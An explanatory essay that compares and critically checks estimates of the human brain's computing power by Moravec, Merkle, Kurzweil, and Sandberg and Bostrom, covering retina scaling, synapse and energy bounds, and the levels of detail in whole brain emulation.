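# Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power compared with those of Merkle, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom

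## What the figures measure and how Moravec reached 10^14

Estimates of the brain's computing power describe how fast a computer would have to run to match a human brain. Hans Moravec, who spent most of his career as a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made his first estimate in the early 1970s and revised it several times. The version discussed most here, from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998), is 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. Other writers' estimates range from 10^12 to 10^43 steps per second.

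The human brain contains about 100 billion (10^11) nerve cells, called neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and passes them to other neurons across contact points called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. A computer works in elementary steps, but authors differ over what they count as one step. Moravec counts instructions. In his 2008 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots*, his examples of an instruction are adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. He measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so 10^14 instructions per second is 10^8 MIPS. Many later authors prefer FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers written in a form like scientific notation. Instructions and floating-point operations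 differ, but the difference is small compared with the disagreements among estimates, which run to many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Most of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions. The first is how much computing power a machine would need to see, talk and plan as well as a person, by whatever internal means. The second is how much it would need to reproduce what the brain's neurons and synapses do. The third is how much it would need to copy one particular brain closely enough that the copy remembers and behaves as the original does.

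The answers can differ greatly even for a device engineers understand completely. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of the V100, a processor chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked and allowed one operation per transistor per tick would conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers only about 10^14 FLOP/s.

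Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job. The computer scientist Merkle mainly estimated how much work the brain's parts do, in *Brain limits* (1989). The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given more than one kind of figure, in books published in 1999, 2005 and 2024. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford, asked what it would take to copy a brain and set out eleven levels of detail at which one might try.

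| Author | Question | Headline figure, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Do the brain's job | 10^14 instructions |
| Merkle | Count the work of its parts | 10^13 to 10^16 operations |
| Kurzweil | Do the brain's job, partly by counting its parts | 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Kurzweil (2005 only) | Copy one particular brain | 10^19 calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy one particular brain | 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on detail |

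### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's figure is a functional estimate. He took a piece of nervous tissue whose job computers could already do, worked out how much computing that job requires, and scaled the amount up to the whole brain. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Anatomists know its structure well, and robot builders had already written programs for similar work. Light-sensitive cells feed several layers of neurons. The last layer, about a million ganglion cells, sends its output down the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina processes about ten such images a second.

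A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one motion. The rest is multiplication:

- 100 instructions × 1 million detections = 10^8 instructions per image
- 10^8 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the brain's volume divided by the retina's = 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

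Moravec based the figure of 100 on long experience, and it can be checked against an older essay. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) reported that a tightly hand-coded filter took at least ten seconds to process a picture of 256 by 256 points on a PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories of the time. The PDP-10 ran about a million instructions a second, so the filter used roughly 150 instructions per point. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) later gave "a few hundred" instructions per detection, which would double or triple the final answer, but he left the total at about 10^14.

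An estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. Each such group gets a million instructions per second, as much as an AI workstation of the 1980s.

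Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, thought this saving was possible, but argued that engineers would learn how to make it only after they had human-level AI, unless they could build the thousand-neuron modules without first building a whole brain. He estimated that simulating every neuron individually would take 10^17 operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's 10^14.

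### Neurons, volume or weight

The multiplication by 100,000 is the weakest step. In the 1998 paper, Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume is therefore under 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is more than 30,000 times as large. This is consistent with a factor of 100,000 but does not establish it.

In the 2008 article, Moravec scaled by weight instead, and counted only the layer of the retina that processes images, which is a tenth of a millimetre thick. He put its weight at 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second, and he rounded this up to 10^14. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who puts the weight of the human retina at 0.4 grams. With that weight, the brain is only about 4,000 times heavier than the retina, and the estimate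 drops to 4 × 10^12.

Scaling by neurons gives an even lower figure of 10^12, using Moravec's 1998 counts of 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, a ratio of 1,000. Merkle also scaled a retina calculation by neurons, but he used wider ranges and got 10^12 to 10^14.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had published a figure of 10^13. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) restates the estimate as a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion for the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec writes that the book scaled by neuron count, and that he switched to volume in the 1990s because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The arithmetic does not quite fit this account, because going from 10^9 to 10^13 takes a factor of 10,000, ten times what his 1998 neuron counts allow. That factor is midway, in orders of magnitude,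 between the 1,000 he would get from neurons and the 100,000 he would get from volume. Carlsmith quotes a line from the book in which Moravec already notes that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so he may have chosen a factor between the two. In any case, the tenfold rise between 1988 and 1998 came from a change in how he scaled from the retina to the brain, since his estimate for the retina stayed the same.

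Readers challenged the new measure at once, and the journal printed their comments with Moravec's replies. In the first comment, the economist Robin Hanson complained that the paper made no attempt to anticipate objections (Hanson 1998, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*). Sandberg argued that the retina and the brain are built too differently to compare by volume, and that by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. He concluded that 10^8 MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small", which must be a slip, since his ratios make it too large.

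Moravec answered that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, and suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

Moravec's numbers imply that an average brain neuron does a hundred times the work of a retinal one (1,000 instructions per second against 10). Synapse counts make this difference more plausible. Sarpeshkar gives the retina about a billion synapses, or ten per neuron, while the brain has at least a thousand per neuron. Scaling by synapses would put the whole brain at 10^14 to 10^15 instructions per second, at or above the figure from volume. This support is modest, though, because Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion came from.

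Sandberg also made a component estimate, which multiplies the number of brain parts by the operations each performs. He grouped the neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 10^8 columns joined by 10^14 links. Assuming 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, he reached 10^16 instructions per second. Moravec rejected this approach, replying that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He was estimating the computation needed to do the brain's job, whereas Sandberg was counting the operations of its parts.

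### The Deep Blue check

Moravec looked to chess for independent support for his retina calculation. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue's chess play would have taken such a computer about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's 10^8 MIPS estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so he took the near-even match as support.

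The match gives Moravec's estimate very little support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The figure of one thirtieth comes from dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate under test. Had Moravec kept to 10^13, the implied efficiency would have been about a third, and at 10^16 it would have been about one in three thousand. It is hard to see what observation would have ruled either out. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, adds that hardly anyone but Kasparov could manage one thirtieth, which makes the number look even more fitted to the case. At most, the match counts against estimates below about 3 × 10^12, and only if a grandmaster's brain does as much work per move as a machine searching by brute force.

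A second cross-check uses memory. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, allows one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 10^8 megabytes in total, and notes that well-balanced computers have about one megabyte per MIPS. At that ratio, the brain would need 10^8 MIPS. But he says the ratio holds because people configure computers to work at human speed. That makes it very weak evidence of how fast a brain computes.

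### Is the retina typical, and is that all it does?

Scaling up from the retina makes sense only if the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram. Moravec admitted that most of the brain remains mysterious, but thought its neurons seemed to do about as much computing as those of the visual system. Sandberg doubted this because the retina is a highly optimised, repetitive structure that has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing.

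Moravec granted that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He thought the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Because vision matters so much for survival and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary tissue, in which case 10^14 is too high. But 10^14 could be too low, since the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent and may have evolved better solutions. By 2000 he was calling the step from retina to whole brain "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better turned up.

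A later commentary, the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, concluded that the estimate was too high and settled on 10^13 to 10^14. It pointed out that the retina is probably highly optimised, does not learn, and does not consist mainly of wiring as the brain does. The first and last of these differences favour a lower figure, but the lack of learning seems to favour a higher one, since a brain needs computing power for learning and a retina mostly does not.

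Another reader, Paul Hughes, objected that neurons contain an internal skeleton of microtubules, and that if these take part in computation, the estimate must rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a good answer. He had based his estimate on what the whole retina delivers rather than on neurons, so it already covered any mechanism that contributes to the result, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

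That condition is where the estimate has aged worst. The retina, as Carlsmith reports, does a good deal besides detecting edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to light levels that vary by some nine orders of magnitude in the course of a day, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Pricing all of this is difficult. One approach is to take artificial neural networks that predict the actual spikes of ganglion cells and count what they cost to run. Carlsmith uses two:

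- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network, a type common in image processing, on salamander cells responding to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7, where the reliability of the retina itself is 0.8.
- Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, on primate cells. It captured around 80 per cent of the variation that a model could explain.

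The convolutional network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of one ganglion cell. Nearly all of that goes into early layers that many cells can share, so the amount per cell depends on how many cells one network serves. It is about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s in a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, and about 10^7 if one network could serve 2,500. Carlsmith uses 10^7. The recurrent network takes about 10^5 operations per 0.83-millisecond step, or 10^8 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith assigns all of it to one cell because he has no better rule. For a million ganglion cells, the total is 10^13 FLOP/s with the convolutional network and 10^14 with the recurrent one. By the second figure, one retina would need as much computing as Moravec estimated for the entire brain.

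The totals below scale the three retina figures up to the brain on various bases. Totals from the first figure are in calculations per second, and those from the other two are in FLOP/s.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the convolutional network's 10^13 | From the recurrent network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
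| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith treats the higher columns as weak evidence, and he seems right to. The networks' size reflects their designers' choices, and nobody had shown that much smaller ones would fail. Predicting every spike of every ganglion cell is also closer to modelling the retina's parts than to doing its job, since a robot that needs to find edges does not have to reproduce the eye's exact pulses. Carlsmith compares the networks with an image classifier that, run ten times a second, uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to process colour images of 224 by 224 points. That is about half of what the salamander network uses on a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50, and the classifier recognises objects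 as well as edges. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate. If they are, the higher columns can be right only if the functions Moravec left out take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as edge and motion detection combined. Carlsmith would find that surprising.

The networks could also understate the computation the retina's work requires, since neither includes adaptation to light and researchers trained both on a narrow range of images. The rest of the brain learns more than the retina and has many more feedback loops, though several retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. He gave more weight to component estimates, from which he took a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

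## Merkle and Kurzweil: estimates from synapses, energy and brain regions

In 1989, nine years before Moravec's paper, Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in three ways: from its synapses, from the retina and from its energy use. He thought neither MIPS nor FLOP/s quite suited a brain, so he mainly counted synapse operations, each of which is one spike crossing one synapse.

For his synapse estimate, Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, each passing on about 10 spikes a second. That makes 10^16 synapse operations per second.

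Merkle estimated the retina's computing power much as Moravec did. He allowed 100 additions for each result from a ganglion cell, where Moravec allowed 100 instructions, but he assumed each cell produces 100 results per second instead of 10. With a million ganglion cells, the retina would perform 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure. Merkle then scaled this up by the number of neurons. The textbook he used listed 10^8 neurons for the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain, so he multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and estimated that the brain performs 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second.

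Merkle reported in 1989 that his estimate agreed well with Moravec's, which was then the 10^13 of *Mind Children*, as Moravec had not yet published 10^14. With the usual count of 10^11 neurons, Merkle's ratio of brain to retina is 1,000 and his total is exactly 10^13. His estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's, but he multiplied it by 1,000 where Moravec's 1988 figures imply 10,000, so the two differences cancel. With Moravec's later factor of 100,000, he would have reached 10^15. The agreement is weak evidence because both men scaled up from the retina by the same method, and Merkle thanks Moravec for comments on the article.

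### The energy of a spike

Merkle's energy estimate, which does not depend on the retina, divides the brain's power by the energy of one basic operation. This gives an upper bound on operations per second, because the brain cannot perform more operations than its power supply allows.

The operation he priced was the movement of a spike along an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. The fibre's membrane stores electric charge, as a capacitor does. Each passing spike discharges it, and the cell has to charge it again. Merkle worked out the energy of one jump as follows:

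- Capacitance of the gap: 30 square microns of membrane at 1 microfarad per square centimetre = 3 × 10^-13 farads
- Capacitance of the insulated stretch: 500 times as long, at 1/250 of the capacitance per unit of area = 6 × 10^-13 farads
- Voltage: 60 millivolts across the resting membrane, plus about 50 from the difference in sodium concentration = 0.11 volts
- Energy: ½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² = about 5 × 10^-15 joules

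He put the brain's power use at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, because much of the energy is not used for computing. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second. The choice of wattage makes little difference, since even the full 25 watts would raise the result only to 5 × 10^15. Later papers give lower figures than his 25 watts, with 20 in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* and 12 in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*.

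To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which neuroscience textbooks did not normally give. He guessed it from how fast people see. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal crosses at most 100 synapses. It probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, and one jump equals one synapse operation.

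This guess covers only the synapses a signal crosses one after another, but axons branch, and a single spike reaches thousands of synapses at nearly the same time. According to *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), the average neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and 17,500 synapses, or 175 per millimetre. Correcting this alone would raise Merkle's bound to 3.5 × 10^17.

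But Merkle also based his energy figure on the type of fibre that uses the least energy. He warned that spikes use more in the fine branches inside the cortex, which mostly lack myelin. Lennie calculates that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, about a third of it to send the spike along the axon. If the brain runs on 20 watts, that comes to about 4 × 10^-10 joules per spike and 10^-12 joules per millimetre of axon, more than 200 times Merkle's figure. Spread over a neuron's 17,500 synapses, the total energy of a spike is about 2 × 10^-14 joules per synapse, only four times what he assumed, so his two errors nearly cancel. The comparison is rough because Lennie left out the myelinated fibres that run between parts of the cortex, which are the kind Merkle had in mind.

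Merkle's upper bound of 2 × 10^15, based on energy, is a fifth of his synapse estimate, so by his own figures the brain would not have enough energy for all the spikes he assumed. He called the bound "only slightly smaller" than the estimate and did not discuss the difference further. The two figures are just compatible, since he thought the bound could be wrong by a factor of ten. They would also fit better if synapses pass on far fewer than 10 spikes a second.

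### How often neurons fire

Lennie's paper supports that explanation. He estimated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. From brain scans that measure sugar consumption, he worked out that the cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. Half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, drives the pumps that move charged atoms across cell membranes. The pumps use 1.3 × 10^21 of it just to hold cells at their resting voltage, which leaves about 0.4 × 10^21 for spikes. Divided among 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, this is enough for each to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

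The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large amounts, so a 10 per cent error in the larger one would change the estimated firing rate by more than 40 per cent. Lennie also had to scale up his figures for energy use from an analysis of rat neurons. Yet when he set five uncertain quantities at once to values that reduce the energy needed for spikes or increase the energy available, the rate rose only to 0.94 per second. By his main estimate, an average rate of 1.8 per second would make the cortex alone use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At Merkle's 10 per second, the cortex would need about four times the brain's entire supply.

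Ten spikes a second is an ordinary rate for an active neuron, and neurons in monkeys can briefly reach 100 during a task. But experimenters recording from single cells find active neurons more easily than silent ones, so their samples probably overstate the average firing rate. Lennie calculates that only about one cortical neuron in 300 can be firing strongly at any moment.

At Lennie's firing rates, Merkle's 10^15 synapses perform between 1.6 × 10^14 and 9.4 × 10^14 operations per second instead of 10^16. Lennie's data also lower Merkle's energy estimate, to about 10^14 synapse operations per second. Merkle allowed 10 of the brain's 25 watts for computing, but Lennie estimates that restoring the charge balance after spikes takes only 13 per cent of the cortex's energy. If the rest of the brain is similar, a 20-watt brain has 2.6 watts for spikes. These corrections remove the conflict between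 Merkle's two figures, but the agreement is not independent confirmation because both corrections use Lennie's data.

Carlsmith assumed 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The Alignment Forum essay *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI* quotes this range but lowers its upper end to 10^14.

### What Merkle's range covers

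Merkle concluded that the brain has a "raw computational power" of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. The lower end is the middle of his retina range, and the upper end is his synapse count. The range mixes two units, additions and synapse operations, so its width does not measure his uncertainty about either. Merkle acknowledged the difference, remarking that an addition seems the more powerful operation, so it was no surprise that the brain performs fewer of them.

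He was less careful about computers. He expected that a desktop machine performing 10^25 logic-gate operations per second would one day equal a billion to a trillion people, which is 10^25 divided by the two ends of his range. This counts one switch of a logic gate as a whole addition, although a digital computer needs many gates to add two numbers.

Merkle (1989) had already defended the usefulness of such a figure in a newsgroup reply that June to Thomas Donaldson, who had asked about its significance. Merkle agreed that a machine would also need software and a suitable architecture. But he argued that because the brain already performs its tasks, engineers know at least how well a device of that capacity can perform them. A device with a million times the capacity could do the same work a million times faster, provided its designers could copy the brain's methods. On this argument, his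 estimate is an amount of computing that would be enough. A better design might need much less, and Moravec was counting on that kind of saving.

### Kurzweil's count of connections

Kurzweil began with a component estimate as well. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, an essay from about 1992, gave the brain 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, taking one calculation to be one event at one connection between neurons. He kept the figure in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and was still using it in March 2001, in Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*. The derivation is a single multiplication:

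10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Elhefnawy (2022), who recounts this reasoning on a blog, adds that Kurzweil thought the brain might actually run at about half that speed.

Kurzweil's result is only twice Merkle's 10^16, but he assumed a tenth as many synapses, each operating 20 times as often. His figure of 200 operations per second looks like a maximum rather than an average. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he gives a connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows it to act at most 200 times a second. At the rates Lennie calculates, the same 10^14 connections would pass on between 1.6 × 10^13 and 9.4 × 10^13 spikes per second. The higher figure is just below Moravec's 10^14.

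Counting all 200 calculations per second makes sense for a simple simulation, which updates every connection at each tick of its clock, whether or not a spike has arrived. A program that acts only when a spike arrives would avoid most of that work, so the higher figure depends more on how the program is written than on the brain.

### Three regions of the brain

By 2005 Kurzweil had moved to functional estimates for his main figure. He took three parts of the nervous system that researchers had modelled and scaled each one up to the whole brain.

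| Part modelled | Computing for that part, per second | Scaled by | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 instructions | Weight, × 75,000 | About 10^14 |
| Hearing regions that locate sounds | 10^11 calculations | Neurons, × 1,000 | 10^14 |
| 10^4 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 calculations | Neurons, × 10^7 | 10^15 |

The retina estimate is Moravec's. The estimate for hearing comes from the engineer Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software that does the work of several regions of the auditory system. One use of the software was to separate the voices of people in a room during teleconferences. Listeners locate a voice partly by the tiny delay between its arrival at one ear and the other, and the program measures the same delay between microphones. Watts estimated that matching human performance at locating sounds takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed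 that the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. This is an upper bound, because 0.1 per cent was his minimum. If the regions contain one per cent of the neurons, the total drops to 10^13.

The third model, from the University of Texas, simulated a patch of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. It used 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, which gives 10^15 per second for 10^11 neurons. This is the least convincing functional estimate of the three, because the number of calculations per neuron partly depends on how much detail the model's makers chose to include.

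Kurzweil treated the closeness of the three results as support for the method. But that closeness depends on his scaling the retina by weight and the other two by neuron count. The retina has about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so scaling it by neuron count as well would have given 10^12, and the three results would have spanned a factor of 1,000.

Scaling by size does not reconcile the cerebellum and retina estimates either. In *Will our children become cyborgs?*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, the blogger polymath07 (2024) says the cerebellum holds about three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. At 10^4 calculations per second per neuron, the cerebellum would need 7.5 × 10^14 calculations per second. Scaling that up by volume gives 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain, about 75 times the retina result. It is also unclear whether the estimates use the same unit,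 because Kurzweil uses "calculation" both for Moravec's instructions and for events at a connection.

### Where 10^16 and 10^19 come from

Kurzweil chose 10^16 to be cautious, reasoning that the study of how brain regions work was still at an early stage. The figure is ten to a hundred times the results he derived from the three models, and its closeness to his older estimate based on connections is a coincidence. In *About The Author*, a page on the website for his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he confirms that he had derived about 10^14 in 2005 and used a range up to 10^16 "to be conservative".

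Kurzweil expected computing power to grow so quickly that even an estimate a thousand times too low would delay his forecasts by only about eight years. He therefore had no strong reason to choose carefully between 10^14 and 10^16.

Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 calculations per second is for copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality, which he thought might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He reused his earlier multiplication, 10^14 connections each acting every five milliseconds, and rounded the product to 10^16 events per second. He then allowed about 1,000 calculations per event, because dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, do more than add up their inputs. Without the rounding, the result would be 2 × 10^19. He regarded his figure as an upper bound.

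Critics have argued that Kurzweil's estimates leave out too much of what happens inside neurons. Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, criticizes him for relying on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updating it. Dettmers lists later findings, including that a neuron's connections process information instead of acting as passive cables, and that neurons can learn without firing. He thinks the first finding alone raises the brain's computational complexity by several orders of magnitude.

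This objection is strong against the 1999 figure, which allows one calculation per event. It is weaker against 10^19, because Kurzweil had already multiplied by 1,000 to account for this kind of processing. It mostly fails against the models of the retina and of hearing, as the microtubule objection did against Moravec, because those models match the output of a whole region. Kurzweil also made a new estimate in 2012, contrary to the complaint that he never updated it. He used more recent neuroscience and his own model of human thinking, and again arrived at 10^14.

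### The return to 10^14

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil appears to have dropped the margin. The reviewer polymath07 reports that he now puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, down from 10^16 in 2005. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of points from the book, includes a recollection that in a 1993 debate with his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil also argued for about 10^14 calculations per second "to begin to emulate human intelligence". That is hard to reconcile with the 2 × 10^16 he was publishing at about the same time, unless by "begin" he meant something well short of full emulation.

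Kurzweil gives a different figure in an interview from the same month as the book, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He says he had estimated "about a trillion calculations per second", or 10^12, which is a hundredth of the figure that the reviewer and the club both attribute to the book. This was a spoken remark in a hastily prepared transcript, and is probably a slip for a hundred trillion.

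Neither the review nor the club's list explains the change from 10^16. It cannot come from repeating the 1999 multiplication with the speeds he now quotes. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still puts human neural processing at several hundred cycles per second, which with 10^14 connections would give more than 10^16. Most likely, he returned to the figure his functional estimates had given since 2005. According to polymath07, he also argues that if 10^14 proves too little, computing power will soon afterwards be sufficient to simulate the protein activity in every neuron. He would then no longer need a margin in his estimate, since growth would make up any shortfall.

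Kurzweil's figure is now the same as Moravec's, but the two are not fully independent, because one of the three models behind Kurzweil's 2005 estimate was Moravec's model of the retina. Watts's work on hearing, also in Kurzweil's 2005 book, is better support for 10^14 because it concerns a different sense and rests on a program that engineers used.

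## Sandberg and Bostrom: estimates by level of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a table of estimates from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, whereas Moravec, Merkle and Kurzweil each settled on a figure or a range. The report is a roadmap for scanning a brain and copying it in software. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, whose participants included Merkle and Robin Hanson.

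Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces only a system's outward behavior, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal processes that cause it, down to a chosen level of detail. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by imitating how the other's processor and memory handle bits, but not the currents in its circuits. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an update of the roadmap, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the person would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

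Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original brain under the same noise. It does not have to match the original spike for spike, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even two perfect copies would drift apart. To count as a copy of a particular person, the emulation must have activity that resembles that person's brain more than any other, and it must keep most of the person's memories and skills.

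### Scale separation and the eleven levels

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the builders can leave out. They can omit fine detail if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its behaviour on a larger scale is not sensitive to exactly what happens on a smaller scale. Computers have this property, because an engineer can predict a program's output from the bits alone, but turbulent fluids do not, because small eddies keep changing the large ones.

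The brain's scale separation might lie at the synapse, so that a simple rule could replace the chemistry of each connection. It might also lie lower, between individual molecules and their concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it less likely to lie higher, where only the combined activity of small columns of neurons would matter. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes have large effects. If the brain had no scale separation, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. Since nobody knew where the separation lies, the roadmap could not give just one estimate.

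Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven levels from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Level 1 consists of broad modules like those in classic AI programs, and level 2 consists of brain regions and their connections. Level 3 represents groups of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 follows the spikes of every neuron and the changing state of every synapse. Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the voltages and currents in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals per compartment, including the neurotransmitters that carry signals across synapses. The remaining levels go down through proteins and single molecules to quantum states.

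Models at the lower-numbered levels need less computing power but far more understanding of the brain. To write a level 1 model, a programmer must know what each part of the brain does and how. A level 10 model requires knowledge of only basic mechanics, but the computer must track some 10^25 molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore put question marks instead of processing figures at levels 1 and 2. They did the same at level 11 because they thought a model at that level might be impossible in principle.

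### The arithmetic

For the other eight levels they used one formula:

entities × operations per entity per step × steps per second = FLOP/s

| Level | What it adds | Entities | Operations per entity per step | Steps per second | Stated total, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of neuron groups | 10^13 connections among 10^8 groups | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes and synapses | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
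| 5 | Voltages and currents inside neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

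The level 3 figure is 10^13 connections × 1 operation × 100 steps per second = 10^15 operations per second. Ten years earlier, Sandberg had suggested almost the same calculation to Moravec, but with ten times as many connections.

The level 4 estimate of 10^18 operations per second does not follow from its printed factors. Ten operations per step, at 1,000 steps a second, come to 10^15 operations per second for 10^11 neurons, or 10^19 for 10^15 connections. The stated total fits one operation per connection per millisecond, which is probably what Sandberg and Bostrom intended. The 10 would then be the number of operations needed to update a neuron at each step, and all the neurons together would add only a thousandth to the total. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004), a comparison that the roadmap cites, is consistent with this reading. In it, several simple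 models of a spiking neuron take between 4 and 13 operations per millisecond.

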